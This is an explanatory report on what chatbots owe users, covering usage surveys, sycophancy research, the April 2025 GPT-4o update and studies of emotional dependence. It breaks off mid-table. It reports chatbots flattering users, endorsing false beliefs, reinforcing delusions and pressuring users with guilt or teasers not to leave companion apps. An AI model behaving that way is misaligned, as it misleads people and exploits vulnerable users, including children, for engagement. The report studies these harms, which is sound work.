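# What AI chatbots owe their users: wellbeing, emotional dependence and the protection of minors in China and the West

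## What it means for a chatbot to have duties to its users

An AI chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever a person types. Most people use chatbots for searching, schoolwork and office tasks. Many also tell them about quarrels, loneliness and illness, sometimes during a crisis, and many of these users are children. A duty to a user is something the user can fairly expect without asking for it, such as an honest answer or a sensible response to a message about suicide, even if providing it costs the company money. Companies, courts and regulators in China, the United States and Europe now disagree about what those duties are and who must meet them.

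### Assistants and companions

A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or the Chinese app Doubao, takes on any task its user brings. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for a continuing personal relationship, in which it acts as a friend, partner or fictional character. Character.AI and Replika are well-known American examples. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

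A rule that covered only companion apps would miss most of the conversations it was meant for. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used AI built for companionship. Many writers nevertheless treat companions as a separate kind of product. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) distinguishes companions such as Character.AI from ChatGPT and Claude, and Vosloo and Aptel (2025), in *Beyond algorithms*, describe companions as apps designed to form bonds with their users.

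The assistants have also become more relationship-seeking over time, according to the same paper, which scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Vosloo and Aptel expect chatbots in general to acquire personalities and to take more initiative with children. The same person may use ChatGPT both to fix a spreadsheet and to talk about a divorce. This is why the definition above says "designs, or uses", and why Chinese law defines its category of "human-like interactive services" by sustained emotional interaction.

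### How many people confide in chatbots

The firmest figures for American adults come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks down the same survey by age and shows that the share seeking emotional support falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over.

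Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because their questions are broader. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Euronews (2026) reported an AXA and Ipsos survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries, in which more than six in ten sought mental health advice from AI. That figure is so far above Pew's that it is unlikely to be a share of all adults. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief that collects such figures from several countries, acknowledges that there are no robust epidemiological data yet.

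Company statistics look far smaller than survey results because they count conversations rather than people. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", meaning that they involved emotional support, advice or companionship. Someone who asks for help with a hundred emails and, once, for support after a broken engagement would count as a user of emotional support in a survey, but only about 1% of their conversations would count as affective in a company's log.

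Estimates of the share of American minors who have turned to AI for emotional support or to discuss personal problems range from about one in eight to one in three. Pew Research Center found in autumn 2025 that 12% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 16% had used one for casual conversation. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed; 19.2% had, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and most of them had told nobody. The highest figure is from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. A quarter of those who had discussed such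 things with AI said they sometimes feel it understands them better than most people do.

China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, according to *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告*, the 57th official statistical report on internet use from the China Internet Network Information Center. Of these users, 26.4%, or roughly 159 million, were 19 or younger. The report's list of purposes ranges from answering questions (76.0%) to writing code (10.8%) but doesn't include companionship or emotional support.

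The Chinese evidence on confiding therefore comes from narrower surveys, the best of which covers children. *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou, 2026) describes a study by the China Youth and Children Research Center of more than 8,500 primary and secondary pupils in seven regions in the summer of 2025. Over 60% had used AI, and over 35% chatted with it or shared their feelings. The 35% is probably a share of AI users, since 71% of the same group reported using AI for homework, more than the share of pupils who seem to have used it at all. If so, slightly over a fifth of all pupils chat with AI or confide in it. The 35% figure is close to Common Sense Media's 37% for young American users, though the Chinese question also covered idle chat.

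The evidence on young Chinese adults is weaker. Sixth Tone's *China's Gen Z Embraces AI* reports that about 40% of Gen Z respondents to a survey by the social platform Soul used AI for companionship every day, but Soul surveyed its own users, who had already turned to an app for company. Xinmin Weekly (2026) gives a lower figure, reporting that 16.5% of young people treat AI as an "intimate other" they go to for comfort. Some older adults also use AI for companionship. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, 168 of 427 Chinese respondents aged 60 to 89 did so, though this describes only one group and isn't a national rate.

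### What "wellbeing" can mean

None of these figures shows whether the conversations do people good, which depends partly on what "good" means. It can mean momentary satisfaction, or how pleased a person is with a reply while reading it; considered preference, or what the person would want after calm reflection; or bodily and mental health, which a doctor may judge better than the person can.

Pleasing a user, respecting her considered wishes and protecting her health can require different replies, as an invented example shows. A doctoral student writes to an assistant at one in the morning. She has slept four hours a night for two weeks, her chapter is due on Friday, and she asks the assistant to tell her the chapter is good so that she can keep going. Calling it excellent would please her, and she might well press the thumbs-up button. But she has always said she would rather hear of a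 mistake from a friend than from her examiners, and she has knowingly decided that the deadline is worth two bad weeks. A reply that respected this would point out that the second half of the chapter does not support its claim and offer to help repair it by Friday. It would hurt to read and keep her up until three. A reply that put her health first would urge her to stop work, sleep and ask for an extension, but she did not ask for that advice and, on reflection, does not want it.

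No single reply does best on all three counts. There is a strong case for a chatbot to follow an adult's considered preferences unless the adult risks death or serious harm to their health. The case is weaker for a twelve-year-old, whose settled wishes parents and the law do not usually treat as final. This is one reason rules for minors are so different from rules for adults.

Each meaning also needs its own measure. A rating given on the spot measures satisfaction, a question asked weeks later comes closer to measuring considered preference, and clinical scales for depression or loneliness assess aspects of health. When Pew asked American adults how chatbots affect their own happiness, 8% said they help, 5% said they hurt and 36% said they do neither. For relationships, the figures were 6%, 7% and 35%. These results are mildly reassuring, but they are people's own assessments, and someone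 who is slowly becoming dependent may not notice. Frequent use is also weak evidence that chatbots serve people well, since 45% in the AXA and Ipsos survey were dissatisfied with the advice they got.

### How a chatbot gets its behavior

The kind of wellbeing a chatbot serves depends on how its developer, the company that trains the model, trained it. The developer first gathers an enormous amount of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each guess, a procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the correct continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent way of responding. Given a message full of despair, it might produce a kind answer, a cruel one like those found on internet forums, or more despair, since its training text contained all of these.

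The developer then trains the model on sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer, and after that on ratings of replies. In the classic version, people read two replies to the same message and mark the better one. Because human raters are slow and expensive, the developer uses their verdicts to train a second model that predicts which replies they would prefer. This second model scores a very large number of replies, and the developer gradually adjusts the chatbot's model toward those that score well. In an automated variant, an AI model compares the replies, following written principles. The result depends on what the raters or the principles favor. The model will learn to mention a crisis line if the guidelines favor replies that do, and it can learn to flatter users if raters simply pick the replies that please them.

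More layers are added after training. The company that runs the service writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. For example, the company might instruct the model to act as a homework helper for pupils aged 11 to 14. Filters, which are often smaller models, check the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and can block a reply or display a hotline number. The service also has ordinary app features, such as memory of earlier conversations, notifications, voices, age checks, timers and parental controls.

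A default is the behavior a model shows unless a user, a business customer or a law changes it. A protective default can be built into the model's training, its standing instructions, a separate filter or the app. A default trained into the model applies in every product that uses the model, but it is a strong tendency, not a guarantee, and can weaken in long or unusual conversations. Standing instructions take minutes to rewrite, which helps in an emergency but also makes them easy for a business customer to remove. Engineers can test a filter separately, but it stops only the kinds of message they designed it to catch. Some protections have to be features of the app, because a model that receives only text cannot detect that a user is thirteen or has been typing for five hours unless the app supplies that information.

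### Who has to do what

The phrase "what chatbots owe their users" covers the model's behavior, the provider's product and the state's rules. A model is not a legal person and nobody can sue it, so in practice the companies behind it bear any duty about its behavior. It still makes sense to hold that behavior to a standard, much as an engineer can call a bridge unsafe before anyone has settled who is to blame.

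The provider is the company that offers a chatbot to the public, whether or not it trained the model. A small firm can rent a large developer's model, write a system prompt that tells it to play a devoted girlfriend, and sell subscriptions. China has a separate registration process for applications built on another company's model. By the end of 2025, according to CNNIC, 748 generative AI services had completed a filing with the authorities, and another 435 applications or functions that use a model someone else had already filed had registered with local offices. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) notes that its recommendations to business may apply differently to the company that develops a system and the one that deploys it.

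Suppose a fourteen-year-old tells a companion character at two in the morning, on a school night, that nobody else understands her. The model can answer warmly without presenting itself as a replacement for friends. Only the provider knows the hour and the age on the account, and only the provider can end the session or alert a parent. A good reply does little good if the same app sends her "I miss you" notifications until dawn. The state can require the same limit of every provider, so that careful companies do not lose customers to less careful ones. It can also decide when a parent's claim to know outweighs a child's claim to privacy.

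### "China" and "the West"

Governments have made these decisions differently. Below, "China" means the mainland, where the central government's rules apply, because Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan have their own laws. The most important of these rules are the Interim Measures, which have regulated human-like interactive services since 15 July 2026. "The West" means the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and occasionally other democracies such as Australia.

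Neither China nor the West is uniform. American rules on chatbots come largely from individual states and the courts, while the European Union passes common laws and leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities. UNICEF, comparing six jurisdictions as of May 2026, notes that few have adopted any measures specific to chatbots. Within China, local offices share the work of registration, and users differ widely in how well they can look after themselves online. CNNIC found that 57.8% of urban internet users had mastered at least one of the digital skills it asked about, compared with 33.2% of rural users. Some companies also serve users both in China and abroad. The Shanghai firm MiniMax, for example, has offered the companion app Xingye in China and another, Talkie, abroad.

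## Why models flatter users and how that can be reduced

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. A chatbot would be sycophantic if it called the doctoral student's flawed chapter excellent, but not if the chapter deserved the praise. Researchers who measure sycophancy therefore have to separate unwarranted agreement from warranted agreement, and much of the dispute about its causes concerns how well they have done so.

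### How ratings turn into a reward for agreement

The usual explanation starts with the reward model, the second model that developers train on raters' choices and then use to score replies. The standard formula for learning those scores, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference between two of them into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include raters' reasons for their choices, so if they slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the scores will also reflect that preference.

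*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,060 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public set of ratings from Anthropic. Raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. Leaving out the ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time. Working the formula backwards, its lead in score is the natural logarithm of 35.5/24.9, or about 0.35. As an illustration, we can assume that the replies differ in nothing else and that the same lead applies when the user is wrong.

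The developer next trains the chatbot toward high-scoring replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that in an idealized version of this step, training multiplies the odds of each reply by e^(β × score), where β is how strongly the developer optimizes for score. If a model initially endorses some false belief in 20% of its replies, the share rises to 26% with β at 1, 60% with β at 5 and 90% with β at 10. The raters in this example had only a mild preference for agreement, which the training amplified.

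In practice raters also reward accuracy, which discourages agreement with wrong answers. To see which effect is stronger, Shapira and his coauthors took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring reply from ever larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. This procedure can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the reward model learned about that sort of question.

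### How much of the blame belongs to ratings

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) linked flattery to the way replies are rated. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The paper also analyzed 15,000 pairs of rated replies and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply a rater would prefer. The effect was small, though, as no single feature of a reply changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also counted in a reply's favor.

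In the same study, training against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others, and the model was already sycophantic before that stage began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the models had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before training on ratings started. That training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The earlier training on sample conversations seems to matter more, partly because it uses 7 to 43 times as many examples.

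This is good evidence against blaming ratings alone, but ratings may still have affected the small models indirectly. Larger commercial models wrote many of those sample conversations, and their developers had already trained them on ratings. Raters' preferences also vary from group to group. Bhattacharjee's team found that on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between replies, voters leaned toward agreement by 23 points when a user made an invalid moral claim. In a dataset with annotators from five countries, the annotators leaned slightly against agreement. Ratings probably strengthen a tendency that models mostly acquire earlier, and the size of the effect depends on the developer's choice of raters and instructions.

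Models can still learn to flatter users when an AI grader replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded replies that validate the user's views and penalized those that challenge them. A small Llama model trained with instructions emphasizing such qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite qualities. The researchers chose these 20 qualities because they seemed likely to cause problems. A random set increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

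### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known failure of this kind, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it praised almost anything. It also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down.

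OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat quality showed good results. So did its A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version while the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company released the new version because the test results were good. A test of whether users like a model was bound to miss sycophancy, because flattery makes users like a model more.

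OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, as noting that OpenAI's own behavior specification had a section instructing the model not to be sycophantic. The company then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over bad behavior even when A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced changes to training methods and system prompts. This account rests on the company's own early assessment, which contains no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage came from the thumbs data and how much from other changes, such as those to memory.

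### What the benchmarks show in 2026

Researchers now have many tests of the kind OpenAI lacked. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) ran several of them on one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with different system prompts. The middle column below shows the results for the model in its default state.

| Measure (%) | Told to put accuracy first | No special instructions | Told to agree and validate |
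|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the user's stated opinion on language technology (50 is neutral) | 54.8 | 71.7 | 89.5 |
| Validates the user when discussing personal matters | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 |
| Accepts the user's framing without question | 20.3 | 50.5 | 71.6 |
| Clears both parties when each tells their side of the same quarrel | 19.4 | 24.6 | 62.7 |
| Answers correctly after repeated pushback | 81.9 | 59.6 | 8.7 |
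| Answers general-knowledge questions correctly, without pushback | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 |

The last row shows that the prompts changed whether the model stuck to its answer, but hardly changed what it could answer. The rows also measure more than one trait. Validating someone's feelings can be appropriate, while telling both parties to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong is hard to defend.

Models differ greatly in how often they flatter users. Bhattacharjee's team wrote 3,298 messages containing claims whose validity they had labeled in advance, and sent them to 14 American models. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with some Claude models near the low end. On average, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. The messages were simulated, and the companies have since released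 newer models, but the wide range makes it hard to argue that flattery is inevitable in language models.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, on questions about personal life. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. All the questions were in English, so the results may not apply to conversations in Chinese.

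### What a flattering reply does to the person reading it

The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read an AI reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model set up either to affirm or to disapprove.

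Flattery made participants surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. Their willingness to apologize, take the initiative or change their behavior was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined quarrels. In the real conflicts it was 10% lower, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 50% of the flattered participants apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not protect them from these effects. Participants still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

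These experiments were careful, but they had no neutral condition, an important weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The 10% gap is between people a model backed and people a model criticized, so part of it may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The results firmly support the claim that one conversation can shift a person's judgment of a quarrel, but they cannot show whether the shift lasts or ends any friendships. Longer studies have begun to appear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks.

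### Warmth and accuracy

One of Cheng's experiments also varied the tone of replies, and a friendly style had no significant effect on how far they swayed people. But tone does affect what a model says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o and Qwen, on ordinary conversations in which the replies had a warmer style but were meant to keep the same content. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

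To check whether retraining itself was the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This makes a trade-off between warmth and accuracy likely, at least when developers train for warmth without protecting accuracy, but it doesn't prove that a warm model must be unreliable. Doctors learn to give bad news gently without changing the diagnosis, and developers could include examples of this in the training data. For now, warm models are most likely to give wrong answers to users who have just said they are sad.

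### Long conversations and delusions

The most serious worry concerns delusions, fixed false beliefs that a person holds against strong evidence. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation so far. Suppose a user writes that strangers on the bus are sending him coded messages, and the model treats this as plausible. That reply becomes part of the text the model continues from. When the user comes back with more detail and more certainty, a reply that contradicted him would have to depart from everything before it. A friend would by then have become alarmed or ended the conversation, but the model can keep going. If the app has a memory, the premise can also carry over into the next day's conversation.

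Researchers have measured parts of this process. When Bhattacharjee's team placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. A long conversation full of personal material raised it by about 2 points, while an equally long one about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.5 points. The problem therefore seems to be personal content rather than length alone. But the researchers had written these conversations beforehand, with invented users, so the models could not build on their own earlier flattery, which the account of a delusional spiral depends on. OpenAI reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

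The evidence about people is weaker still. Cheng's participants became more convinced that they were right about everyday quarrels, but no ethics board would let a researcher assign people to a chatbot that reinforces their delusions. The remaining evidence comes from chat logs, case reports and lawsuits alleging that flattery contributed to deaths. Some logs show a chatbot agreeing with a deluded user hundreds of times, but researchers can't tell from them whether the user would have become just as ill without it. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may well spend more time with a chatbot because of the illness. It is reasonable to think that sycophantic models make some delusions worse, but these studies don't establish how often this happens or whether a chatbot can cause a delusion in someone who was previously well.

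### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is a system prompt. As the table above shows, telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first raised its accuracy under pushback from 59.6% to 81.9% and lowered its general knowledge score by about one point. But in a study of 200 people who discussed policy questions with one of the versions, participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, all on five-point scales.

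Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. In the worked example above, a penalty of 0.35 would exactly cancel the raters' lean and leave the model endorsing the falsehood in 20% of its replies, as it did at the start. The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy but does not remove what was already there. It also requires a reliable way to detect during training when a reply agrees with something false, which is difficult when the user only hints at the belief. The paper proves mathematically that this is the smallest sufficient correction, but does not test how much usefulness it would preserve in a real model.

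If Yang's team is right about where sycophancy comes from, developers should start earlier, with the sample conversations. The team's paper recommends this but doesn't test it. The closest to a measured gain comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to respond in a cold style. The effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point reduction. However, few people would want a cold companion, and the study did not ask users what they thought of the colder models.

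Steering changes a model's internal numbers while it runs. Yang and colleagues recorded these numbers when a model gave a flattering answer and when it gave an unflattering one, took the average difference, and subtracted it as the model wrote. On a 100-point sycophancy scale, OLMo 3's score fell from 27 to 16. Two other models' scores fell by 5 or 6 points, which could be chance because there were only 20 test prompts. Coherence dropped by 3 points at most. The method is promising and takes little compute, but the evidence so far comes from very small tests on small models.

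Limiting personalization may also reduce flattery. The effect of a user profile shrank from 7 points to between 2 and 4 when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Bhattacharjee's team suggests withholding profiles when a task calls for factual correction. Users would then have to repeat information the chatbot already has on file.

All of these remedies face the objection that users choose agreeable models, so a provider that cuts flattery may lose customers to one that doesn't. It is also fair to ask who is entitled to overrule an adult's taste. The accuracy-first prompt's lower ratings support this objection. Yet in the same experiment, the versions told to flatter did no better than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, so a provider seems to gain nothing by adding flattery to an already agreeable model. The accuracy-first prompt also changed the model's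 manner as well as its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain cannot say which of the two people disliked. If it was the manner, a more tactful prompt might recover much of the lost approval.

The appeal to choice also assumes that people know what they are choosing. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the flattering model as "objective," "fair" or "honest." Someone who prefers a reply because he thinks it is impartial has not knowingly chosen flattery, and his considered preference may be quite different. Flattery does not do measurable harm in every task. When 198 people used the various versions of GPT-5.4-mini to improve an email, the final emails were equally good. The case for limiting flattery is strongest when people want a judgment they will act on, such as whether to apologize or whether a symptom is serious. Competition for users gives providers little reason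 to limit flattery themselves, which helps explain why China's Interim Measures forbid excessive catering to users.

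## How emotional dependence on chatbots forms and what experiments found

People are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for emotional needs so heavily that its absence distresses them or it displaces other people in their lives. Fondness or daily use alone doesn't count, since someone can chat with a character every evening and hardly notice when the app is down. Flattery probably contributes by making a chatbot easier company than most people. Dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so researchers have to follow the same users for much longer than one conversation.

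### How attachment builds up

Emotional dependence on a chatbot starts with its availability. It answers at any hour, while a friend may be asleep or tired of the subject. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Some turned to AI for support when nobody else was around, or to avoid bothering people. Doing this once is harmless, but someone who keeps choosing the chatbot may get out of the habit of asking anyone else.

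People who use chatbots heavily also tend to confide in them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start confided in them more a year later and used them more for companionship. Early confiding did not predict heavier use later. This suggests that heavy use leads to intimacy more than the reverse, although nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not take the second survey.

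People can also become attached to general-purpose assistants. For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to discuss emotional or social matters with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for ten minutes a day over five weeks. Their reported attachment rose by 33 percentage points compared with that of 60 people who used AI as usual. One of the suggested activities was trying to befriend the AI, so the result shows what can happen when people try to bond with an assistant, which most users don't do.

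Memory lets a chatbot refer back to last week's quarrel or a sister's name, and users come to value that shared history. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 Chinese adults with emotional ties to Doubao, DeepSeek, Talkie and similar apps. Thirty-three of them described distress when the AI became unavailable or lost its memory.

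In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues used steering, the technique described earlier, to test the effects of simulated affection. In their trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the model, ranging from cold to warm. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the relationship. The researchers also varied whether the model could draw on earlier conversations and whether the topics were personal or political.

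On a 100-point scale, people felt 10 points better understood by the warmer versions and were 6 points sadder when those conversations ended. Memory made almost no difference to attachment, although participants clearly noticed it. Even without memory, people rated the warmer versions 13 points more personalized, so warmth alone can apparently make users feel known. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version and lower with the warmest. The median model released in 2025 was slightly cooler than that moderately warm version.

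Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, their sadness at parting, a sign of attachment, grew. The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated one extra such case for every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one. This looks like an early form of dependence, but it is a trend in ratings, not a diagnosis. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model.

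### When a chatbot resists a goodbye

Some chatbots also make it harder to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then announced that it was leaving, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. In some, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others it hinted at a secret or a selfie, and in a few it described physically holding the user back.

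The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies. The users were simulated, so real customers may meet such pressure more or less often. The companies may not have planned it, since a model might have learned to play clingy characters from romantic fiction. But companies that earn money from advertising and subscriptions have little reason to remove the behavior.

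The same researchers then tested whether the pressure keeps people chatting. In their experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the companion claimed to have one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it existed only for the user, they stayed for 42 seconds.

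Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, accounted for much of the extra activity. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others. These results show that a manipulative reply can delay someone's exit by a minute or so, but not whether hundreds of such replies would make a person dependent.

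### How researchers measure dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured dependence with the ADS-9, a nine-item version of the Affective Dependence Scale. Psychologists wrote the scale to measure dependence on other people, and researchers have since reworded it for chatbots. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it. A higher average means greater dependence.

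Newer scales are based on how chatbot users describe their own experience. Chen's team turned its interviews into a 20-item questionnaire, the Human-AI Affective Bonding Inventory, and tested it on 673 Chinese users. It covers the feeling that the AI really cares, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. A high score indicates a strong bond but not necessarily an unhealthy one.

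All such scales depend on what people notice and are willing to admit. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, 74 of the 290 young adults agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, yet on average these 74 disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales. Much of this gap probably arises because "dependent" can mean either emotionally or practically dependent. Most of the 74 said they relied on AI for schoolwork, decisions and everyday questions, and only five used it for companionship. The ADS-9 may correctly classify them as not emotionally dependent but fail to detect a practical dependence that worried them.

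The month-long British trial measured behavior as well as self-reports. At the end, participants could say goodbye to their AI if they were willing to spend extra time on it, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, and those who said goodbye reported much more distress at parting. Some were probably just being polite, but politeness alone wouldn't explain the difference between the two groups.

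In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out pure role-play. They looked for signs of overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or handing important judgments to the chatbot. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but harm was visible in only 10.5%. A provider that treated every sign as an emergency would therefore interrupt many people who showed no evidence of harm. But transcripts reveal only the harm that users write about, so the true rate could be higher.

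### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The trial by Fang and colleagues, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is one of the most detailed tests of how a chatbot's design affects dependence. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of conversation. Participants used text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They discussed a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for; a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped technology; or any topic they liked.

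The table gives the main regression coefficients for the end of the trial, adjusted for each person's starting level, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. A plus sign means a higher score.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal prompts instead of free choice | More time per day (people's own choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
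| Socializing with people (0–5) | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

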